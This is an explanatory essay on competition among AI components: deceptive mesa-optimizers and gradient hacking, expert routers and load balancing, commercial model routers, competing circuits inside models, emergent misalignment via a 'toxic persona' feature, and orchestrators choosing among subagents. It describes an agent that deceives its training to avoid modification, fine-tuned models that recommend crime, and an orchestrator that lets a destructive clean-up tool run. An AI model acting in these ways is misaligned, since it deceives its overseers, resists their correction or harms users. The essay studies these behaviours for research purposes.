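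The paper illustrates this with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five attempts, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its objective and it reaches B only that one time. If it goes to A twice, it stays unmodified and can reach B in the remaining three.

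This is also a contest for control, but between different possible versions of the network. The training procedure is the arbiter, and the training score is the bid. The deceptive version wins partly because it is right about what training rewards and when training will end, since its strategy works only if those beliefs are true. So a winner can model the arbiter accurately and still be badly misaligned.

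### Are the parts agents?

Demski and Garrabrant say that treating an AI's belief-forming and action-choosing parts as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic". Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that carries out a search, and they warn that it does not mean a subsystem or subagent. Their argument would apply to part of a network only if that part were itself an optimizer.

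Others think it useful to describe minds as made of agents. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wants a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. It might describe, for example, an AI in which one part tracks being helpful and another tracks avoiding harm. One critic replied that a human mind is "modeled very poorly as a composite of multiple agents" and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. A craving can override a plan to save money without any strategy, and may only need a strong association with past rewards.

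Joint training is a second reason for doubt. When one procedure trains a whole network, each adjustment improves the same overall objective given the current values of the other weights, as Hubinger and colleagues note. A part would therefore have no separate objective, and training would tend to weaken any part that raised its bid in a way that made the whole network do worse.

Suppose one process sets both efforts in the earlier contest model to maximise the expected worth of the winner minus the total cost of effort. Effort by the worse subsystem adds to that cost and makes the outcome worse, so the best amount is zero. At *β* = 2, the better subsystem wins about 64% of the time, compared with 37% when each subsystem had its own payoff. At *β* = 10, it wins about 95% of the time. Sharper competition helps the better subsystem when the payoff is shared, so the capture in the original example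 came from combining sharp competition with separate payoffs and unequal costs.

It also seems hard for a part of a network to resist training. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports a failed attempt to build by hand a small subnetwork that steers how training changes the larger network, but notes that the failure could reflect a lack of creativity.

One answer to the objection comes from evolution, which also selects whole organisms. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) found mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible decision-making system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though it serves a single purpose. In the model from *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010), a population whose decisions come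 from modules arranged in a hierarchy eventually grows faster than one whose modules are fully connected, and conflict within individuals persists.

These results show that selecting for the performance of a whole system may not remove conflict between its parts, but they don't establish that the wrong parts win. In Livnat and Pippenger's case, the best system possible within the limits has conflicting parts, so removing the conflict could make the system worse.

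A stronger reply is that training improves performance only in the situations it covers. In the model of the pigeons whose pecking lost them food, the pecking reaction has no separate interest, yet it won because its inherited weight did not suit the experiment. A jointly trained network could fail in the same way if a part that was useful in training kept its influence after conditions changed.

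Training can also settle on a poor arrangement because it improves a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues argue informally that parts that are useful by themselves tend to develop before parts that depend on many others. A simple stand-in for the objective could therefore gain influence before the network can pursue the objective itself. The objection also doesn't apply to systems whose parts receive separate rewards, as agents from different developers might.

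### Conflict without separate minds

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) offers a way to study conflict between a network's parts without assuming they have thoughts or plans. It defines a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as possible next words. The network combines these distributions by taking a weighted average of their logarithms, which matches how different parts of a network add their contributions to the final scores. A subagent "benefits" if the combined distribution puts more weight, on average, on outcomes to which the subagent gives high probability.

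Suppose there are only two possible words, and one subagent gives the first a probability of 90% while the other gives it 20%. With equal weights, the combined probability is 60%. The first subagent would benefit only if this probability were above 90%, and the second only if it were below 20%, so both are worse off by their own measure. Lee and colleagues prove that with two outcomes, two subagents that disagree can never both benefit. With three or more outcomes, some sets of subagents can all benefit.

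This gives a precise meaning to the claim that parts of a network pull in different directions. The parts may not be agents in the everyday sense, because the definition counts any distribution that contributes to the output as a subagent.

Most of the failures described so far don't require subsystems to be strategic. Arbuzov's evaluators have no memory, language or strategy, and noise alone makes the less accurate ones win. The contest model from Drousiotis and colleagues doesn't assume that modules deliberate, but it does need something to adjust each module's effort according to how often that module wins and what the effort costs. A simple learning rule could do this without foresight. Only the kind of deception that Demski and Garrabrant or Hubinger and colleagues describe requires a subsystem that represents the arbiter and acts on predictions about it.

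Frequent wins by a low-worth subsystem are therefore weak evidence that it is scheming. A better clue would be how its bids respond when the arbiter changes what it checks. Bids that are merely noisy should not change, and bids shaped by reward should change gradually as the new check produces wins and losses. A subsystem that models the arbiter could change its bids as soon as it learned of the new check, before winning or losing under it.

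## What are learned routers trained to pick?

A router is a learned function that sends each input to one or a few of several experts or models. The router calculates every expert's score itself, usually before any expert has run, so the experts can't raise their own scores. If a poor expert keeps being picked, the cause is how the router learned to score experts or what its training rewarded.

The design goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991). Their experts were small neural networks that all received the same input. A further network, the gating network, gave each expert a probability of being used. If expert *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and outputs *o*ᵢ when the right output is *d*, the error is

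*E* = *p*₁(*d* − *o*₁)² + *p*₂(*d* − *o*₂)² + … + *p*ₙ(*d* − *o*ₙ)²

Training reduces *E* by adjusting both the experts and the gating network. When an expert's error on a case is below the weighted average, the gating network becomes more likely to send that expert similar cases, and less likely when the error is above it.

Jacobs and colleagues got better results from a related formula that also divides the learning unevenly. Under it, expert *i*'s share of the learning from each case is

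*r*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(−(*d* − *o*ᵢ)²/2) / (the sum of the same expression over all experts)

Suppose two experts start with equal probabilities and their squared errors are 1 and 4. The expert with the smaller error gets 82% of the learning from that case and the other gets 18%. The gating network also moves its probabilities from an even split towards 82% and 18%. Over many cases, a small difference between the experts can grow into a division of labour.

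The test was to tell apart four vowels spoken by 75 people. The vowels formed two easily confused pairs, and different experts specialized in different pairs. The mixtures correctly identified 90% of the vowels from new speakers. Ordinary networks were equally accurate but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with almost no chance of being picked.

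### One token, four experts

Many recent language models apply this idea inside their layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many experts, and a router saves computation by picking only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, has 30.5 billion weights but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts and runs eight of them per token.

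*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The router multiplies the token's vector by a table of learned weights to get a gate score *s*ᵢ for each expert. It keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores (top-*k* routing). A softmax then turns their scores into shares that add up to 1, with expert *i*'s share *g*ᵢ proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ). The layer's output *h* is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by that expert's share.

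Suppose *k* is 2 and experts A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. A and B run, with shares of 73% and 27%. Real outputs are vectors, but here A outputs the number 6 and B the number 2. The layer then outputs 0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 2, or about 4.9. If the best output for predicting the next token would have been 10, and C would have produced 10, training gets no signal of this because C didn't run.

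The formula for the training signal makes the gap explicit. If *C* is the prediction error and *E*ⱼ is the output of expert *j*, the slope of the error with respect to that expert's score is

∂*C*/∂*s*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ × ∇*C* · (*E*ⱼ − *h*) if expert *j* ran, and 0 if it did not

Here ∇*C* is the slope of the error with respect to the layer's output. A's output of 6 is closer to 10 than the blend is, so A's score rises, while B's output of 2 is further away, so B's score falls. C's score doesn't change. If B's score fell below 0.5, the router would pick C, but only because of evidence against B. Training also pushes the outputs of A and B towards 10, and as the blend improves, B's score falls more slowly.

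### Early luck and even loads

A router that learns only from the experts it chooses can end up choosing the same few. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a cycle in which the router picks better-trained experts more often, so the others get less training and fall further behind.

For example, suppose two experts, A and B, both start with an error of 10, and the router always picks the one with the smaller error. Each use lowers A's error by 10% and would lower B's by 20%. If the router picks A first, it will pick A every time after that. After 20 uses, A's error is about 1.2 and B's is still 10, so A is the correct pick by current error. But with the same 20 uses, B's error would have fallen to about 0.1.

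The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that training tries to reduce along with the prediction error. One widely used form is

*λn*(*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ)

where *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of choices that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts share the work equally, every *f* and *P* is 1/4 and the penalty is *λ*. If two experts take everything, it is 2*λ*. Besides preventing collapse, even loads make a model faster when its experts sit on different processors, as *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) points out.

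This penalty doesn't measure how useful an expert's output is. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) shows that a common variant reaches its minimum only when every expert gets equal use, and argues that this hinders specialisation. Equal use and specialisation conflict most when demand is uneven. If each token goes to one of four experts, strictly equal loads limit each expert to 25% of tokens. If 40% of tokens are computer code and one expert is best at code, at least 15 of every 40 code tokens would then go to a worse expert.

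DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, balances the load across its experts mainly by adding an adjustable bias *b*ᵢ to each expert's score when the router picks the top *k*. The method comes from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which reports that a weak balancing loss leaves loads uneven and a strong one harms the model's performance. After each batch of training text, *b*ᵢ goes down by a fixed step if the expert was overloaded and up by the same step if it was underused. Each chosen expert's share of the output still depends on the original scores, without the bias.

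Suppose the step is 0.1 and the router in the earlier example keeps choosing A and B. After three batches, the adjusted scores are 1.7 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.8 for C and −0.7 for D. C replaces B, and the layer's output improves from about 4.9 to 6.7. But the rule relied only on counts, so it would have brought in C even if C's output had been useless.

*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek found the bias was not enough alone and worked best with a small balancing loss. Both methods send some tokens to an expert to even out the load, rather than because that expert is the best choice. This may still help the network in the long run, since an expert that is worse now can only improve if it gets tokens to learn from.

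### How good are the choices?

Load balancing may get unused experts selected, but it gives the router no signal about which expert would have been better for a particular token. To measure how much this matters, Yoon and colleagues used correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they tried replacing the router's eight experts at the last layer with each of 32 other sets of eight, sampled from the 32 experts with the highest scores. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the actual next token with each set.

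For 79% of tokens the choice hardly mattered, because nearly every set of experts gave the right token a probability above 90%. The router chose poorly on the 7% of tokens to which the alternatives gave an average probability of 50% or less. Its choice gave the right token a probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative. It picked the best of the 33 sets on only 0.8% of these tokens, while a random pick would be best about 3% of the time.

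The gap was between 12 and 25 percentage points in three other models, so it isn't unique to Qwen. But the gap exaggerates how much a better router could gain, because the researchers identified the best set after seeing which token came next, and the highest of 33 results is partly due to luck. The router's choice also ranked among the top ten on 37% of the difficult tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance, so it seems to make middling choices on these tokens rather than especially bad ones.

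To test whether a router could choose better experts, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's weights. When a different set of experts gave a lower error on a difficult token, training raised those experts' scores and lowered the scores of the experts they replaced. Two models then did slightly better on competition mathematics. But on the original solutions, the retrained router still picked the best set for only 1.9% of the most difficult tokens.

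*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) is more favourable. It argues from theory that the router's error usually stays close to the best expert's during training, because the router favours whichever expert is ahead and the extra training extends that expert's lead. This assumes that each token has a single best expert and that the router learns from a weighted mixture of the experts' errors. A top-*k* router gets no information about the errors of the experts it leaves out, and Yoon and colleagues found the better options among those experts.

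### What the experts specialise in

Earlier studies disagreed about whether routers match experts to topics, with one expert for biology, say, and another for law. Some found that experts specialised in subjects, and others found that routing depended mostly on the particular token or on grammar.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe what hundreds of experts do and tested the descriptions on new text. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code. They also warn that a chosen expert may do little, since its output can be a vector close to zero. *MoE Lens* (2026) similarly found that some models rely mainly on a small set of experts, while the rest contribute little to the final prediction.

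Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for subject specialisation in the individual neurons inside experts. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most on text from each subject, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples from the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15–24%. The specialised neurons were spread over experts that also served other subjects, but some experts held more than their share for a given subject and received more of that subject's tokens. Subject therefore matters to routing even though few experts serve only one subject, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed.

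The share of experts with a measurable preference for one language also varies between models. Comparing Hebrew and English, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found such a preference in 56% of experts in a Qwen model and about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

It is also unsettled whether safety-relevant behaviour depends on a few experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that a defence best balanced safety and general usefulness when it adjusted about 10–15% of the experts in each layer. But *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that an apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" largely disappeared when the analysis included every expert the router had chosen.

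Developers may be able to create such a concentration on purpose. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers moved hazardous biological knowledge into experts that they could then remove. One model's score on a test of that knowledge fell from 83% to 32%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 82% to 77%.

### Routers between whole models

A router can also choose between complete models, usually to avoid paying for a strong model when a cheaper one would do. In 2024, Ong and colleagues introduced RouteLLM, which learned from people's votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. It estimated the probability that people would prefer a strong model's answer to a weak model's, and used the strong model only when this probability passed a threshold. The operator could save money by raising the threshold.

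OpenAI brought this approach to a mass audience in August 2025 with GPT-5, which combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router. The *GPT-5 system card* says the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on data about when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

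Fortune (2025) reported that after the launch, many critics attributed complaints about poor performance to the router, and that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model. OpenAI soon added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. In December 2025 it removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, and gave them a fast model by default. OpenAI said this was to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025).

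The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, adds commercial reasons for the rollback. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, which was expensive. A source told WIRED that the router had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said that free users preferred the standard chat experience. These explanations are compatible, since people may well prefer a quick answer and return more often when they get one.

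Automatic switching continued elsewhere for a while. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it into a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. By August, paying individual users had one model for both quick and deep answers, with a slider for how long it should think (OpenAI, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). In late October, business customers still had a setting to add thinking automatically.

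Routers are still common in tools for programmers and companies. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026) describes a service that chooses among more than 40 models. It first removes those that can't handle the request, for example because they don't accept images. It then estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one based on whether the customer wants quality, low cost or a balance. It may also stay with the model already in use if that model's estimated quality is comparable, because the model can reuse stored work from earlier in the conversation. This persistence resembles the bonus that keeps an animal eating, but it is meant to save money and time.

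Auto, the router in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, instead estimates what each request needs. Masseboeuf (2026), in *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*, sent it about 700 requests at the tyre company Michelin and read its logs. Auto scored each message on how much reasoning, code writing, debugging and tool use it seemed to need, then picked a model from a price range set by the reasoning score. All four scores describe the request, so they predict a model's success only to the extent that difficult-looking requests need expensive models. Michelin now opens new chats with one of its two cheapest models instead of Auto.

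In the "cascade" pattern of Copilot Fusion, which GitHub (2026) released in October, an efficient model drafts a response and another model judges whether to accept it or start again with a stronger model. The judge can use the draft as evidence, which a router reading only the question lacks, but the outcome depends on whether the judge can recognise a wrong answer. AI agents that choose among other agents' work have the same problem.

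*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model. Existing routers fall far short of that. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on more than 400,000 test items and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The main reason was that they often failed to pick a model that could answer the question when one was available.

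Part of the gap may be impossible to close. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that even when some model in a group has the right answer, the question may not reveal which one. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly. At least one is right 75% of the time, but a router that sees only the question can't do better than 50%.

### What each training signal selects

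A router that always meets its training target may still pick the wrong winner if the target is misspecified. In a mixture-of-experts model, the main target is to predict the next token. An expert that helps the model continue "bulls get angry when they see" with "red" lowers the prediction error whenever a text repeats that false claim. Later training by reward can change this, but it then selects experts that help produce whatever the reward favours.

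When a router chooses between whole models, its training signals can favour different models for the same question. In a hypothetical case, a fast model answers correctly 70% of the time and costs 1 cent, while a reasoning model is correct 90% of the time and costs 10 cents. 55% of users prefer the fast model's answer because it arrives at once. Measured correctness favours the reasoning model, while user preference and cost favour the fast one.

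Balancing cost against correctness requires putting a monetary value on a correct answer. The reasoning model costs 9 cents more per question and gives 0.2 more correct answers, so choosing it makes sense only if a correct answer is worth more than 45 cents. A correct answer may be worth less than that in a film quiz, but it is worth far more when the question is about a medicine's dose. A router that uses the same value for every question will choose the wrong model in one of these cases, even if it predicts each model's accuracy perfectly.

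User preference works best as a training signal when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* reports a test in which the mathematician Adam Kucharski gave Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, 2,000 simulated comments labelled "UK" and exact copies labelled "US". Copilot's Auto mode described in detail how the two countries differed, while reasoning models solved the task. Someone who did not know that the comments were identical might have been pleased with the false answer and had no reason to switch models. Training a router on switching and preference would then reward its choice of model.

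Correctness is the closest of these signals to what most people want from an answer, but developers can measure it easily only where a reliable check exists, as in mathematics or programming. It also leaves out some things that designers care about. OpenAI's router used to send users who showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle such conversations, and training on speed or correctness alone would not have taught it to do this. The December 2025 change removed this routing for free users. OpenAI justified the change by citing the fast model's better scores on safety tests.

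Signals from live use also share the weakness of top-*k* training, because when a person gets one answer and carries on, the company learns only about the model that replied. If the router never sends legal questions to a cheap model, it can't learn from use that the model has become good at them, unless users switch by hand or the company sometimes sends a question to a passed-over model at random.

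## What happens when circuits inside one language model disagree?

A router selects which experts run, but most of a language model's other components run on every token. When two of these components promote different next words, both add their outputs to a shared running total, and the next word depends on that total. No part of the model selects one component and blocks the other.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, set out how the total builds up. Researchers call the vector that passes through the layers the residual stream, and layer *l* updates it by addition:

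*x*ₗ = *x*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Here *a*ₗ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and *m*ₗ is the output of a block that processes information at a single position. As in Claude, a fixed table turns the final vector into token scores, and a softmax converts those scores into probabilities.

Because the total is a sum, researchers can put one component's output through the same table to estimate how much it raises or lowers each word's score. Suppose "Google" and "Apple" are the only candidates. One component adds 3 to the score of "Google", another subtracts 2 from it, and a third adds 1.5 to "Apple". "Apple" then leads by 1.5 to 1 and has a probability of 62%. Without the second component, its probability would be 18%, even though that component doesn't change the score of "Apple". Such estimates can mislead, especially in early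 layers, so researchers also strengthen, weaken or switch off a component and check whether the next word changes.

### Remembered facts against the prompt

Ortu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, and Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion. They gave each model 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact favours "Apple", and copying from the prompt favours "Google". Copying usually won, with the true answer beating the copied one only 4% of the time in GPT-2 and 30% in Pythia.

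In GPT-2, a few of the 144 attention heads had most of the influence. Several heads in the later layers picked up "Google" from the first sentence and raised its score. Two heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of the opposing effect. They also picked up "Google", but lowered its score rather than raising that of "Apple". Disabling both heads reduced true answers from 4.1% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised true answers to about 50%, and required changing only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values. Altering three values in Pythia had a similar result.

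These heads dampen copying in general, which helps the true answer only when the copied word is false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the heads favor true statements by putting some in the prompt, and found that strengthening the heads could suppress those too.

Memory shouldn't always override the prompt, either. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the 2026 World Cup final, in which Spain beat Argentina. The training data of a model trained before the match has Argentina as world champions, so a prompt that reports the result should override the model's memory. If someone has planted a falsehood in the prompt, memory should override the prompt. And a user who writes "Redefine" may want the answer "Google", which would be untrue but aligned. A general tendency to copy, or not to copy, can't be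 right in all of these cases.

### Larger models and different wording

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results but found that they depended on the choice of prompts. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned cars or electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". On most other subjects, the copied word still usually won even with the two heads strengthened. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the main copying head and strengthening the two most helpful heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either more heads are involved in this model, or the method misses the important ones.

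Rewording the prompt worked as well as altering the heads. Adding a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" after the false statement raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 50%. The model could no longer just finish a repeated sentence. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" lowered the share to 3.4%.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether 31 models with up to 32 billion weights would copy a false statement from the prompt or answer from memory, mainly using questions about capital cities. Larger models relied more on memory, partly because the smallest ones often didn't know the fact. But in Qwen3-14B, a change of phrasing alone shifted reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Inserting a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised copying from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, and lowered it by up to 39 points in the Ministral family.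 A fluent passage that elaborated on the false statement made copying more likely in all 31 models. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

Added text can lead a model to drop a learned answer even without contradicting it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on six models. In over 60% of cases, the models dropped an answer they had learned when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

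Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) can produce a simpler control. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to choose between the prompt and memory. They found a single direction in one layer that acted as a continuous "knob" between the two.

A memorised answer can also override a correct calculation. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose answer is 24, but training had rewarded 48 because of a faulty label. The model repeatedly worked out 24 and then wrote 48, even in consecutive sentences of its final response. The researchers traced this to a "say 48" feature that was active in the problem statement, before the model started its working. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong labels, but found no distressed episodes of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

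### Familiar names and made-up answers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer a question or to decline because it doesn't know the answer. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used it to map which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt, then tested the map by altering those features in the real model.

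When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can find no record of such a person. Features related to sport promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, because features that respond to any conversation with a user activate them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

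Strengthening the "known" features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers needed changes that were large compared with normal activity. They infer they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

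The same circuit helps explain an error that arose without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it declined. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited those "known" features, Claude declined the Karpathy question too. Recognising the name had helped to switch off the default, even though a model can recognise a researcher without knowing the title of anything they wrote.

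*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had found similar signals for known and unknown names and used them to cause both refusals and made-up answers. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how strong the effect can be in Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka calculated the average difference in the model's activity between well-known athletes and obscure or invented ones, and added or subtracted it while the model wrote. Subtracting it raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it cut refusals about the obscure or invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal and often garbled the text.

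The test covered one model and 42 athletes in each group. It shows that this signal can control refusals, but not that the model's own internal response to familiar names normally does so. Three other models in the study never declined a question, although their internal activity also distinguished real names from invented ones. A model's internal activity can therefore mark a name as unfamiliar without affecting whether the model answers.

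The strength of the tendency to guess also matters. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that models represent some relations by a general scheme that easily produces a plausible answer for any subject, even an unfamiliar one. Across 15 relations, a measure of this property correlated with the rate of made-up answers in four models (0.58 to 0.84). If this explanation is right, a refusal strong enough to stop a guess about one relation may be too weak to stop a guess about another.

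### Bad advice and a toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

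To find the cause of the misalignment, researchers compared the activity of GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each in turn. The most effective was one they named the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

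Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so training favours that change. This one change can help with every example at once, whereas mistakes about brakes, oil and tyres would otherwise have to be learned one by one. But it also strengthens the character's other habits, such as recommending crime.

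The feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code. This is what one would expect if the persona's influence has to outweigh others before it changes an answer.

Fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in a model previously fine-tuned on insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the general misbehaviour more than it suppressed the habit of writing insecure code.

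Later work supports the idea that the persona comes from the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with single features and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any narrow training, which suggests that the training strengthens something already in the model.

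### Why these signals win

Repetition, familiarity and a consistent persona are usually signs of a good prediction, but none of them shows that an answer is right. Statements tend to recur within a text, so copying often predicts the next word even when the copied statement is false. When a model recognises a person's name, it has usually learned some facts about that person. In stories, a character who gives one reckless answer is likely to give more.

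How reliably familiarity signals that a model knows the answer depends on the question. Suppose a model recognises 1,000 athletes and knows the sport of 950 of them, and recognises 1,000 researchers but can name a paper by only 300. If familiarity alone determines whether it answers, it will be guessing for 5% of the athletes and 70% of the researchers. The pigeons that lost food by pecking had a similar problem, because their reaction carried a weight that suited most situations but not the one they were in.

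Another cause in the persona case was that the fine-tuning data used bad advice as the target output, so strengthening the persona was an effective way to meet the training objective. In the terms used for other arbiters, the persona had high worth and was misaligned.

### A contest or a sum?

Because the mechanisms' influences add up, the winning word can be one that no mechanism scores highest. Suppose memory gives "Apple" 3 points, "Samsung" 2 and "Google" none, while copying gives "Google" 3, "Samsung" 2 and "Apple" none. "Samsung" wins with 4 points against 3 for each of the others. It would be hard to say which mechanism had control. In the basal ganglia model, by contrast, a clean selection blocks the losing actions.

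The same component can also have opposite effects on different prompts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that most affected how much Gemma-2B relied on memory versus the prompt when the prompt contained a one-sentence false claim. For two of the top four, switching the head off had the opposite effect when the claim was a coherent paragraph. A label such as "memory head" may therefore describe a head's effect on one type of prompt rather than a fixed role.

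The effects of separate changes also don't simply add up. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 3%. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14%. Later components read the running total, so a change in an early layer alters what they contribute. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model twice. They recorded the outputs of selected heads on the first run and added scaled copies of them on the second, which almost completely reversed the preference for the prompt.

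Claude's circuit for declining to answer is closer to a contest, because one group of features directly inhibits another. However, the inhibition that Lindsey and colleagues traced runs one way, from the "known" features to the "can't answer" features, so it works more like a switch that familiarity can turn off than like mutual suppression. Ambiguous inputs also tend to settle into a single reading in Claude's workspace. Neither result requires the parts to be agents with aims of their own.

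## Whose answer does an orchestrator act on?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that gives work to other agents, called subagents, and decides which of their answers to act on. Unlike competing circuits inside one model, subagents give their answers in words, so the orchestrator can compare their reasons and ask for a check. The harness (the software that connects the agents to one another and to their tools) usually labels each subagent, so the orchestrator can also identify which model wrote each answer.

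*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the orchestrator's choice into four steps. Scope is who receives the work, verification is who checks it, adoption is whose advice the orchestrator takes, and execution is who may change the files or systems involved. Different subagents can win different steps. In one case, a user wanted to free disk space, and the installed clean-up tool was destructive. The orchestrator let one subagent run the tool while another only inspected it. A third subagent checked the result after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

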